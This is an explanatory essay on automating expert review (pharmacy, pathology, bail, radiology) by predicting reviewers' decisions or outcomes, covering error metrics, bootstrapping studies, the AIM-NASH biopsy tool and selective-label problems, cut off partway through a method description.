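# Automating expert review by predicting the reviewer's decision, and whether it is safe in high-stakes work

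## What it means to automate a review by predicting the reviewer

In expert review, a qualified person looks at a case and decides whether it passes, fails or needs more work. Pharmacists review prescriptions before patients get the drugs, radiologists review scans, insurance claims adjusters review policyholders' bills, and lawyers review contracts before clients sign. Some organisations now use AI systems to predict what the expert would decide, and let the prediction stand as the decision. Here, the reviewer is the human expert, and a reviewer model is an AI system that its developers built or validated to give the decision a reviewer would give.

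The idea predates current language models. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) sets out the general problem of predicting "slow" judgments, which require research, reasoning and discussion, such as a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. Much of the pressure to automate comes from the volume of work. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) reports that rising numbers of prescriptions and longer lists of available drugs leave hospital pharmacists less time per case and increase the risk of error.

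The example from here on is an invented clinic that receives 1,000 requests to renew a prescription. The clinic should approve 950 of them and refuse the other 50, perhaps because the patient has since started a drug that interacts badly with the old one. A model now reads all the requests in place of a pharmacist, and either approves or stops each one.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the model stops 78 requests, and 40 of those are among the 50 that the clinic ought to refuse.

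| | Clinic ought to refuse | Clinic ought to approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops the request | 40 | 38 (false refusals) | 78 |
| Model approves the request | 10 (false approvals) | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false approval is a case the system lets through but should have stopped. A false refusal is a case the system stops, or escalates to a human, but should have let through. At the clinic, false approvals give ten patients a drug they should not have, and false refusals make 38 patients wait for a renewal they were entitled to.

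Sensitivity is the share of bad requests that the model stops, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good requests that it approves, 912 out of 950, or 96%. Accuracy is the share of all requests that it decides correctly, 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%.

A model that approves everything would get all 950 good requests right and all 50 bad ones wrong, giving it 95% accuracy, 100% specificity and zero sensitivity. Its accuracy differs by only a fifth of a percentage point from that of the previous model, which catches 40 dangerous renewals that this one would approve. Anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the two were nearly equal.

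The same thing happens with real data wherever the cases that matter are rare. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark which of 404 signs and symptoms appeared in hospital admission notes. Each note mentions only a few, so almost all of the 122,412 possible labels in their test were negative. Compared with a physician who read the same 303 notes, the model had an accuracy of 99.3% and a sensitivity of 69.7%. Two physicians compared with each other on 100 of the notes had the same accuracy and sensitivity, so the model probably missed about 30% of the signs and symptoms as much because the task is hard as because the model is weak.

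### What the model is predicting

The table's columns depend on knowing which 50 requests the clinic ought to refuse, and in practice somebody has to choose a source for that answer. A model's target is what developers train or test it to predict, which could be one reviewer's decision, a panel's consensus, or the outcome. Testers also have to choose a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present.

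The easiest target to collect is a single reviewer's decision, since most organisations already have thousands on file. One of the two ways such decisions go wrong is noise, which is unsystematic variation in decisions on the same or equivalent cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote the book *Noise*, and two of them had an insurer's underwriters price identical policies. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Senior executives asked to guess the variation in expert judgments gave a median answer of 10%.

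Bias is error that leans the same way across many cases. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The specialists graded alone, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone had a specificity of 99% for moderate or worse disease, so they rarely reported it where the group later found none. But their sensitivity was only 74% to 82%, so they missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases the group found. Because the consensus was the same three people's later opinion, these figures measure how far discussion changed their minds, and they mostly changed towards finding more disease.

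For numerical judgments, the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, as Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. If the right price for a policy is $1,000, two underwriters who quote $900 and $1,100 are right on average and show only noise, while two who both quote $1,100 show only bias. Both pairs have the same mean squared error. A model can average away the first pair's error if it learns from enough decisions, but it will learn the second pair's error.

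A panel's consensus removes some of both. Adjudication, which means settling a disagreement between reviewers by a further review or a panel, does more than a vote. In the study by Krause and colleagues, a simple majority of the three specialists reached a sensitivity of 88%, and they found the remaining 12% of cases only by discussing the images. But a panel is expensive, and its consensus is still an opinion.

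The outcome is what turns out to be true or to happen in the case, such as a biopsy result or an injury from a drug. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the request, but it can take months to learn and is an imperfect measure of whether the decision was good. Of the clinic's 1,000 requests, the pharmacist on duty might stop 38 of the 50 bad ones and a panel might stop 47, while hospital records a year later might show that nine patients were harmed, because most unwise renewals injure nobody. A developer's choice among these targets determines much of what will count as a mistake by the model.

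### Building the model

Building a model that predicts a reviewer starts with an archive of past cases and the reviewer's decision on each. Who made those decisions, and how carefully, matters a good deal for safety, but archives rarely record how much care was taken. Evans and colleagues note that reviewers of academic papers do not disclose whether they spent ten minutes or two hours. A model trained on hurried decisions will predict hurried decisions. Careful decisions take far more work. Ought, a research organisation that helped run the same project, estimates in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single label could take five hours. Some archives also contain little that a model could learn, because reviewers often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals.

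Published archives can mislead too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) took its reference labels from a public collection of graded knee X-rays, and found that on some images the labels disagreed systematically with both the study's participants and an AI model. Three annotators then regraded the images without seeing the old labels, the model's predictions or one another's grades. The paper describes the new grades as a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement.

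The developers then either train a model or instruct one. To train a model, they show it a case with a known decision, let it predict, adjust it slightly towards that decision, and repeat this many times. Krause and colleagues trained on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and kept 3,737 with adjudicated grades to choose between versions of the model. They found that this small set of better labels improved the model substantially.

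Instructing means giving a general-purpose language model a written description of the task. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five such models on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition, with the official answers as the standard. A clinic's requests don't come with official answers. Instructing is quick and needs no archive, but only the wording of the instruction ties the model to the clinic's own reviewers, so the later comparison with human decisions matters more.

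Most reviewer models score each case rather than answering only yes or no. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), the score lies between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Suppose the clinic's model scores each request for the risk of renewing it. If the clinic lowers the score at which the model stops a request, the model might stop 45 of the 50 bad requests and 95 of the 950 good ones. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, and specificity falls from 96% to 90%. Accuracy drops from 95.2% to 90%, even though the model now lets through five dangerous renewals instead of ten. Setting the threshold means judging how many delayed renewals are acceptable to prevent one injury, and a clinic that leaves the threshold to its software supplier has delegated that judgment. A second threshold can mark out a middle band of cases that the model passes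 to a human, which is called deferral.

Next the developers compare the model's decisions with human decisions on cases that must be new to the model. Krause and colleagues used 1,958 photographs from 998 people, none of whom appeared in the training or tuning images. The people who supply the comparison should also work without seeing the model's decisions, as the physicians did in the study by Pak and colleagues. The test must also include enough of the rare cases. A test on 100 of the clinic's requests would contain about five that should be refused, so a single miss would change the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

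The result of this comparison is usually reported as an agreement rate, the share of cases on which the model and the reviewer make the same decision. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing use agreement with physicians as their test. Under the FDA guidance, the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" are reserved for comparisons with a reference standard, and manufacturers who lack one should report "percent agreement" instead. The level of detail in the decisions being compared also matters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three language models review 300 submissions to a machine-learning conference. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers good enough for a talk and papers good enough for a poster. *Style over Substance?* (2026),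 which covers the same conference, found that one model's scores were closer to those of the human reviewers than a held-out human's were (0.882 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), but warns that such agreement does not rule out systematic bias towards certain kinds of language.

Using such a model raises the question of which decisions it makes alone. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses a model to pick out grant applications that are unlikely to win funding. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* that humans check the applications the model flags, while the rest go to ordinary peer review. Science|Business reported that in one funding call the model screened out about one in six applications, and two people checked each rejection. People therefore have a chance to catch every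 wrong rejection, and a weak proposal that the model misses takes up only some of the reviewers' time.

American health insurers have tended to do the reverse. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors says that insurers' systems approve straightforward requests automatically and send the rest to a human, and that physicians no longer review a random sample of the approvals. Her company's clients want insurers to pay them, so she is not a neutral source, but the clinic would use the design she describes, and there the wrong approvals that no one reviews are the errors that injure patients.

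The last step is to reduce human checking, which is where the savings come from. Usually a person still reviews a sample of decisions after they have taken effect, but these spot checks can easily miss errors. If the pharmacist reads 50 of the 922 approvals in the table, there is about a 57% chance that none of the ten false approvals is among them.

Evidence from checks also goes out of date, because drugs, patients and rules change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates what share of transactions a fraud team can safely leave to a model, given a limit on errors and a set of audited cases. Assuming that nothing had changed since the audits, the method cleared on average between 67% and 84% of the cases in three datasets for automation. With an allowance for drift of 2.5% per period, the share fell to about 5% in two of the datasets and 60% in the third. If an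 organisation cuts back its audits after a good first year, the evidence that justified the cut therefore weakens over time.

There are four main views on automating expert review. Some people would have a model copy the expert's decision, and others would have it predict the outcome instead. A third group would automate only the cases that suit a machine, and a fourth would have a human decide every case. The American Medical Association has taken roughly the fourth position on insurance coverage, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. The groups disagree about what matching experts' decisions proves, how a model's errors differ from a reviewer's, and whether oversight still works after a model has replaced the reviewer.

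## The case for copying the expert's decision

The first reason to copy the expert's decision is that outcomes are hard to collect. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so the centre lacks reliable outcomes to train a model on, but it could have a rating for every call. The invented clinic is in a similar position. It has a pharmacist's decision on every renewal request, but even if it had approved them all, it might have only nine injuries to learn from.

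Some expert decisions can't be checked against a later outcome, such as whether an essay deserved a B or whether a contract clause was reasonable. Evans and colleagues point out that many careful judgments, such as how useful a lecture is to a particular student, are partly about preferences. In such cases the user wants the judgment itself.

Courts and professions also treat expert decisions as the standard. In many countries, a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent asks what a competent colleague would have done. An organisation can therefore defend its model's decisions more easily when they match those of competent colleagues than when they depart from normal practice because the developers found a pattern in the data.

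Finally, a statistical model would be more consistent than the expert. Goldberg writes that a clinician "has his days" and that boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction add noise to his ratings. This noise can only make him less accurate. A fixed model of his judgments would not have it, so the model could in principle be more accurate than the clinician.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

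Psychologists use the term judgmental bootstrapping for fitting a statistical model to a person's past judgments and then using the model in that person's place. The model is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each piece of information in the file by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher chooses the weights that bring these sums as close as possible to the person's own ratings, without using the actual outcomes.

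Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each one as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, then calculated how well the model's predictions and the psychologist's own ratings each correlated with the recorded diagnoses. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation.

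The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they modeled. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons. The result is more surprising because clinicians believed that a linear model was unsuitable and that a reader had to interpret the 11 scores as a pattern.

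The gain was small, though, and at one of the seven sites the psychologists beat their models by 0.07 on average. The reference standard was also a diagnosis by other professionals, so the study shows that the models agreed better with those professionals, but it doesn't establish which patients were really psychotic. Goldberg's practical argument depends as much on cost as on accuracy. Once a model exists, the expert is free to do other work, so an organisation should pay for the expert's judgment on every case only if the expert clearly outperforms the model. None of the 29 psychologists in his study did so.

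Robyn Dawes, who worked with Goldberg in Oregon, found a similar gain in real decisions. For *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971), he compared an admissions committee's ratings of applicants with faculty ratings of the same students some years later. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ones, and the ratings from a linear model of the committee correlated 0.25.

Dawes's best-known paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), shows that such gains owe little or nothing to the experts' sense of how much each piece of information should count. Dawes replaced the weights taken from the judges with random ones, and kept only whether each item should raise or lower the prediction. On Goldberg's patients, the random models scored 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. On the admissions data, they scored 0.39, well above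 the model of the committee. The experts had contributed a sound choice of what to look at and which way it pointed, but the result weakens the case for copying an expert because of the expert's fine judgment.

Two later meta-analyses also found that replacing judges with linear models of themselves improved accuracy on average. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled 249 judgment tasks from 86 articles. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found no clear sign that it mattered whether the judge was a novice or an expert.

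### When the copy beats the original

An equation from the 1960s, the lens model equation, shows when a model of a judge will be more accurate than the judge:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every symbol except the square roots stands for a correlation:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the record. It measures how predictable the world is from what the file contains.
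- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best linear prediction of them from the same record. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a linear policy.
- G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge weights the recorded facts in the way the outcomes warrant.
- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge tends to depart from the linear policy in the right direction.

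The model of the judge always applies the same policy, so its Rs is 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and its accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose the clinic's pharmacist rates the risk of each renewal, with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8. The model of the pharmacist has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For the pharmacist, the first half of the equation is 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.504, because some of the ratings stray from the policy. The two square roots multiply to about 0.43, so the second half is 0.43 times C. If C is 0.05, the pharmacist's departures from the policy are almost all noise, and the pharmacist's accuracy is about 0.53, lower than the model's. If C is 0.5, the departures carry much more real information, and the pharmacist's accuracy rises to about 0.72, higher than the model's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.29.

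Goldberg's psychologists were close to the first case. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C only 0.08. Departing from their own policies lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, while the information they picked up by doing so raised it by about 0.05.

Copying therefore helps by removing noise, but the equation also shows two limits. First, if all the pharmacists at the clinic give too little weight to a patient's kidney function, G falls, and the model's accuracy falls with it. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that judges who share a misconception will pass it on to the model.

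The other limit concerns C. In Goldberg's study the psychologists and the models had the same 11 scores, so C could only reflect clever ways of combining them. A modern neural network can learn many of those combinations, so the gap between the judge and a linear model matters less to that extent than it did in 1970. But a pharmacist may have spoken to the patient, or may know that a certain doctor's notes are always out of date. No model, however flexible, can copy a decision that depends on facts missing from the record. Much of the case for keeping a human decision depends on how often experts have useful knowledge of this kind, which is an empirical question.

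Goldberg's data also suggest that it is better to copy a group of experts than a single one. He averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and these average ratings scored 0.35, higher than the model of a typical psychologist. A model of the average ratings did no better than the ratings themselves (0.33), because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But averaging requires every expert to rate every case. Where experts' time is scarce, Goldberg recommends using a model of the average ratings or, failing that, a model of the expert who agrees with them most.

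### Predicting slow judgments

Averaging the decisions of more experts does little good if they all decided in a hurry. Between 2017 and 2018, Ought and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on how to copy careful decisions when these are too expensive to collect in bulk, partly out of an interest in AI safety. Evans and colleagues discuss the proposal to build AI that decides each step as a human would. They argue that it is promising only if the AI imitates people who have thought the matter through. They suggest that a system making thousands of such judgments a second could be far more capable than a person, while people could still follow what it was doing.

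One proposal was to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and to train a model to predict the slow ones from both. A doctor's guess after 30 seconds is some evidence of what the same doctor will conclude after a full examination, and it takes far less time. If the model can learn in which cases the quick judgment usually matches the slow one, it needs slow judgments mainly for the other cases.

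The team built two tasks to test this. In the first, volunteers used rough estimation to compare two quantities, for example to judge whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it over the next minute, and then had three more minutes to settle on a final answer. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. The periods for this task were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The two tasks produced about 26,500 judgments.

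The researchers then hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms and used them to predict particular people's slow answers. They scored each algorithm by its mean squared error, so lower is better. On the estimation task, always predicting 50% scored 0.138. The best algorithm scored 0.098 when it could train on all the slow answers outside the test set, and 0.114 when it had only about 3% of them, so it kept about 60% of its advantage over the constant guess. On the political statements, the best scores were 0.123 and 0.127, only slightly better than the constant guess's 0.137.

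Even the result on the estimation task is weak support for the plan. People's slow answers were close to their quick ones, so the quick answers looked like better substitutes than a quick judgment would be for a medical examination. The best algorithm also ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person, and used only other people's answers to the same question. It could not have handled a question that nobody had answered, and a reviewer model's job is to handle new cases. The team also could not tell whether the better two-thirds of the participants differed in skill, because half of the participants had answered five questions or fewer. Evans and colleagues conclude that the dataset is unlikely to be a good test of the idea.

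Some of these problems were specific to 2018. The team found language models hard to train on fewer than 2,500 questions per task, whereas current models start with broad knowledge of language and the world. Careful judgments are still scarce, though, and any system of this kind still has to meet Ought's requirement that its predictions stay well calibrated on unfamiliar cases. A model is well calibrated if reviewers would refuse about 80% of the requests to which it gives an 80% chance of refusal. When a case is unlike anything in its training data, the model should detect this and act conservatively, for instance by asking a human or taking an action known to be safe. At the clinic, a request involving a newly approved drug should go to the pharmacist, because the archive contains no decision for the model to copy.

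### Liver biopsies in drug trials

Regulators have accepted a tool that copies expert consensus in a high-stakes field. PathAI's AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The disease used to be called NASH, and PathAI (2025) has since renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. Pathologists grade each biopsy for fat, inflammation, cell damage, and fibrosis, or scarring, which they rate from stage 0 to 4. Researchers use these scores to decide which patients can join a trial and often whether the drug has worked.

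The arguments for copying experts apply well to scoring liver biopsies for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis. The outcomes that matter to patients, such as cirrhosis or a liver transplant, can take years to appear, and trials already rely on pathologists' scores. Those scores are very noisy. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists in one of the validation studies gave the same inflammation grade only 45% of the time and the same fibrosis stage 62% of the time.

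PathAI first trained the tool to find features that 76 pathologists had marked on the images, using 116,346 annotations. It then trained the tool to turn those features into grades, using scores from ten expert pathologists. The model treated each score as an unbiased estimate plus that pathologist's bias. If one of the ten tended to grade cell damage half a point higher than the others on comparable slides, the model would attribute the half point to that person. In use, the tool reports only the estimate. This goes further than Goldberg's models, which kept each judge's bias. But the method can only detect a bias by comparing pathologists with one another, so a bias that all ten share stays in the estimate.

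The main validation study had 1,501 cases from completed drug trials. Two expert pathologists read each slide, a third settled disagreements, and this panel's decision was the reference standard. PathAI then measured how well three kinds of reading matched the panel, using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

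| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cell damage (ballooning) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The tool helped with the two features on which pathologists disagree most and made almost no difference to the others, as we would expect if it mainly removes noise. Consistent with Goldberg's finding about pooled judges, PathAI's consensus of the unaided readings of each slide matched the panel slightly better than a single pathologist with the tool did, although the difference was within the margin the study allowed.

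The tool's consistency depends on the scan. When PathAI ran it five times on the same scans, it gave identical scores. When three laboratories scanned the same slides, its scores agreed 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. That is still well above the rate at which pairs of pathologists agree.

The tool was less reliable on mild disease, which was scarce in the data. Only 0.9% of the validation cases had no fibrosis. Pathologists using the tool were about nine percentage points better than unaided pathologists at recognising stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but worse by about the same amount at ruling it out. Trials mostly recruit patients at these stages, so using the tool would probably let in more people the panel would have turned away.

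The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH in February 2025. Citeline's *EMA’s Newly Qualified AI Tool To Boost MASH Market Dynamics* explains that the agency can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when companies apply for approval of a drug. The opinion covers only the current, locked version, and a major change might require a new qualification. In December, AIM-NASH became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the FDA (2025). The FDA said it qualified the tool because pathologists using it matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Neither agency required evidence that the tool's scores predict patients' later outcomes better than human scores do.

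Both regulators keep a pathologist in the process. The FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation, and the EMA calls the tool a supplement to their review. One pathologist with the tool can do what several independent readers did before. The pathologist checks that the sample is good enough to read, looks for other abnormalities, and then accepts or rejects each of the four scores.

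Pathologists have limited power to reject the tool's score. Under the workflow that the EMA describes, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one point signs off the tool's score. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score is final. In the validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point on 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points on less than 2%. The last two columns of the table are nearly identical because so few differences were large enough for a pathologist to reject the tool's score.

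Someone who favours copying experts would defend this rule because a pathologist who could freely change scores by one point would bring back the noise that the tool removes. However, one point can decide a trial's result. In FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, improving by a single fibrosis stage could be enough for a patient to count as having responded. When researchers rescored the trial with the tool alone, they found a statistically significant benefit that the human scores had not shown. The drug may have had a real effect that noise in the human scores obscured, or it may have changed the tissue in a way that the tool wrongly scores as improvement. Closer agreement with pathologists would not show which explanation is right, but following the patients long enough to see whose livers failed might.

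## The case for predicting the outcome instead of the decision

Advocates of training models on outcomes argue that testing a model's agreement with experts can't reveal mistakes that the experts share. If every pharmacist at the invented clinic wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, the model's approvals of the combination will count as correct in a test against another pharmacist's decisions. Hospital records could reveal the mistake, because patients who take both drugs will fall ill regardless of what the pharmacists believe.

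### What radiologists missed in knee X-rays

*An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) looked for a shared mistake of this kind in the grading of knee arthritis. Radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using a scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss painful damage. A model trained on radiologists' grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would learn to ignore whatever radiologists ignore.

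The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict from the X-ray how much pain each patient reported. They had images and pain scores from 4,172 people in an American arthritis study, and set aside 1,295 of them for testing. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and the others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. So the images contained signs of painful damage that the grades missed, and these signs were more common in Black patients.

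The network explained only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with about 10% for the radiologists' grades, so most of the variation is either not visible on an X-ray or not detected by this network. But the grades influence who gets a knee replacement, and the researchers estimated that using the network's score instead would roughly double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery. A test of agreement with radiologists would have counted those extra knees as errors by the network.

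### Outcomes that the reviewer's decision hides

The arthritis study recorded everyone's pain, whatever grade the radiologist gave. Most organisations see outcomes for only some of their cases, and the reviewer's decision determines which. The clinic can learn whether a renewal injured a patient only if a pharmacist approved it. Suppose the pharmacists approve a dangerous drug combination only for a few unusually healthy patients. The archive will then contain outcomes only for those patients, most of them unharmed, and a model trained to predict injuries may learn that the combination is safe.

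Researchers call it the selective labels problem when outcomes can be seen only for cases that a human decided a certain way. The model should learn P(Y=1 | X), the probability of a bad outcome Y given the record X, but it learns P(Y=1 | X, D=1), where D=1 means that a human made the decision that allowed the outcome to be seen. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections often fail here. They require every kind of case to have some chance of its outcome being seen, but experts who are confident about a kind of case may decide it the same way every time.

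*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. They could train it only on released defendants, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court if released.

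The researchers got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases are assigned almost at random, so both see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They know how the remaining 80 behaved because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing the extra ten to jail.

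Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and its rate of failure to appear was 9.9% lower. With the same increase in jailing, the algorithm would have cut the rate by 20.1%. The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of those the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

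This method can show only what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did. The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm also releases people whom judges jailed. In that simulation, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. To fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify. Money also affects which outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that some defendants pay the bail a judge sets and others don't,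 so two people who receive the same decision can differ in whether they are jailed.

The assumption would fail if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggest and judges could see this in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues found some evidence against this. Like Goldberg, they found that a model of the experts' decisions did better than the experts, so when judges departed from their usual policy, they seem to have added more noise than information.

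A model that predicted the judges' decisions would still have kept their bias. Cass Sunstein discusses the same study in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) and concludes that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants as safe when the charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors create a similar gap in the record when they decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model on tested patients at a large American hospital to predict whether the test led to treatment, either a stent to hold the artery open or bypass surgery. They then used the model to estimate the risk for every patient, tested or not.

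Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. The researchers calculated that more than half of all tests cost more than their health benefits justified. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. The effects of an untreated heart attack tend to show up later, so in place of test results the researchers used what happened to these patients in the following weeks. These patients had heart attacks and other serious heart problems, or died, at high rates.

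Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between shifts to check whether the doctors had good reasons not to test these patients, such as a detail in the conversation that never reached the record. Some groups of staff test more than others, and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during a shift that tested more did better afterwards, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests. If the doctors had been leaving out only patients who didn't need a test, the extra tests would not have helped the high-risk patients.

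Doctors tended to err by relying on too few pieces of information and giving too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained to predict whom doctors test would have learned to do the same and scored well for matching their decisions. But the researchers' own target also depends partly on doctors, because a doctor decides whether a tested patient gets a stent. Deaths and later heart attacks are therefore better evidence.

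### When the outcome is a poor stand-in

Training a model on outcomes can lead to errors as bad as those from training it on experts' decisions. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex health needs. The developers had trained the software to predict the cost of each patient's care, since sick people usually cost more and every insurer has the bills.

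The software predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so they cost less. The target didn't include doctors' opinions, but it still reflected years of decisions about who got treatment. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the software had ranked patients by illness, the Black share of that group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers worked with the developer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness by 84%.

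De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this kind of mismatch the construct gap, meaning the difference between the recorded outcome and what the decision is really about. In the health-cost study, it was the difference between cost and need. A successful intervention can create the same gap. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent away the patients who most needed help.

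Anyone who favours predicting outcomes has to defend the choice of a particular outcome. Failure to appear in court is close to what a New York judge is supposed to consider, and reported pain is close to what a knee operation is meant to relieve. At the clinic, a model trained on hospital admissions would treat a prescription renewal as a success even if the patient felt ill for weeks but never went to hospital, whereas a pharmacist might know that the renewal had gone badly.

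### Using experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a compromise. They would have a model learn from experts on the cases that experts consistently decide the same way, and from outcomes on the rest. An archive usually contains only one expert's decision on each case, so nobody can simply count how often experts agree. The method estimates it in these steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the record, and pick out the cases where it is nearly certain of the decision. In the main study, the threshold was 95%.
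2. Check that this certainty doesn't come from one or two people. For each expert, calculate how the prediction would change if that expert's decisions counted slightly more in training. Keep the case if the influence is spread over several experts who mostly push the same way, or if no expert has a noticeable influence.
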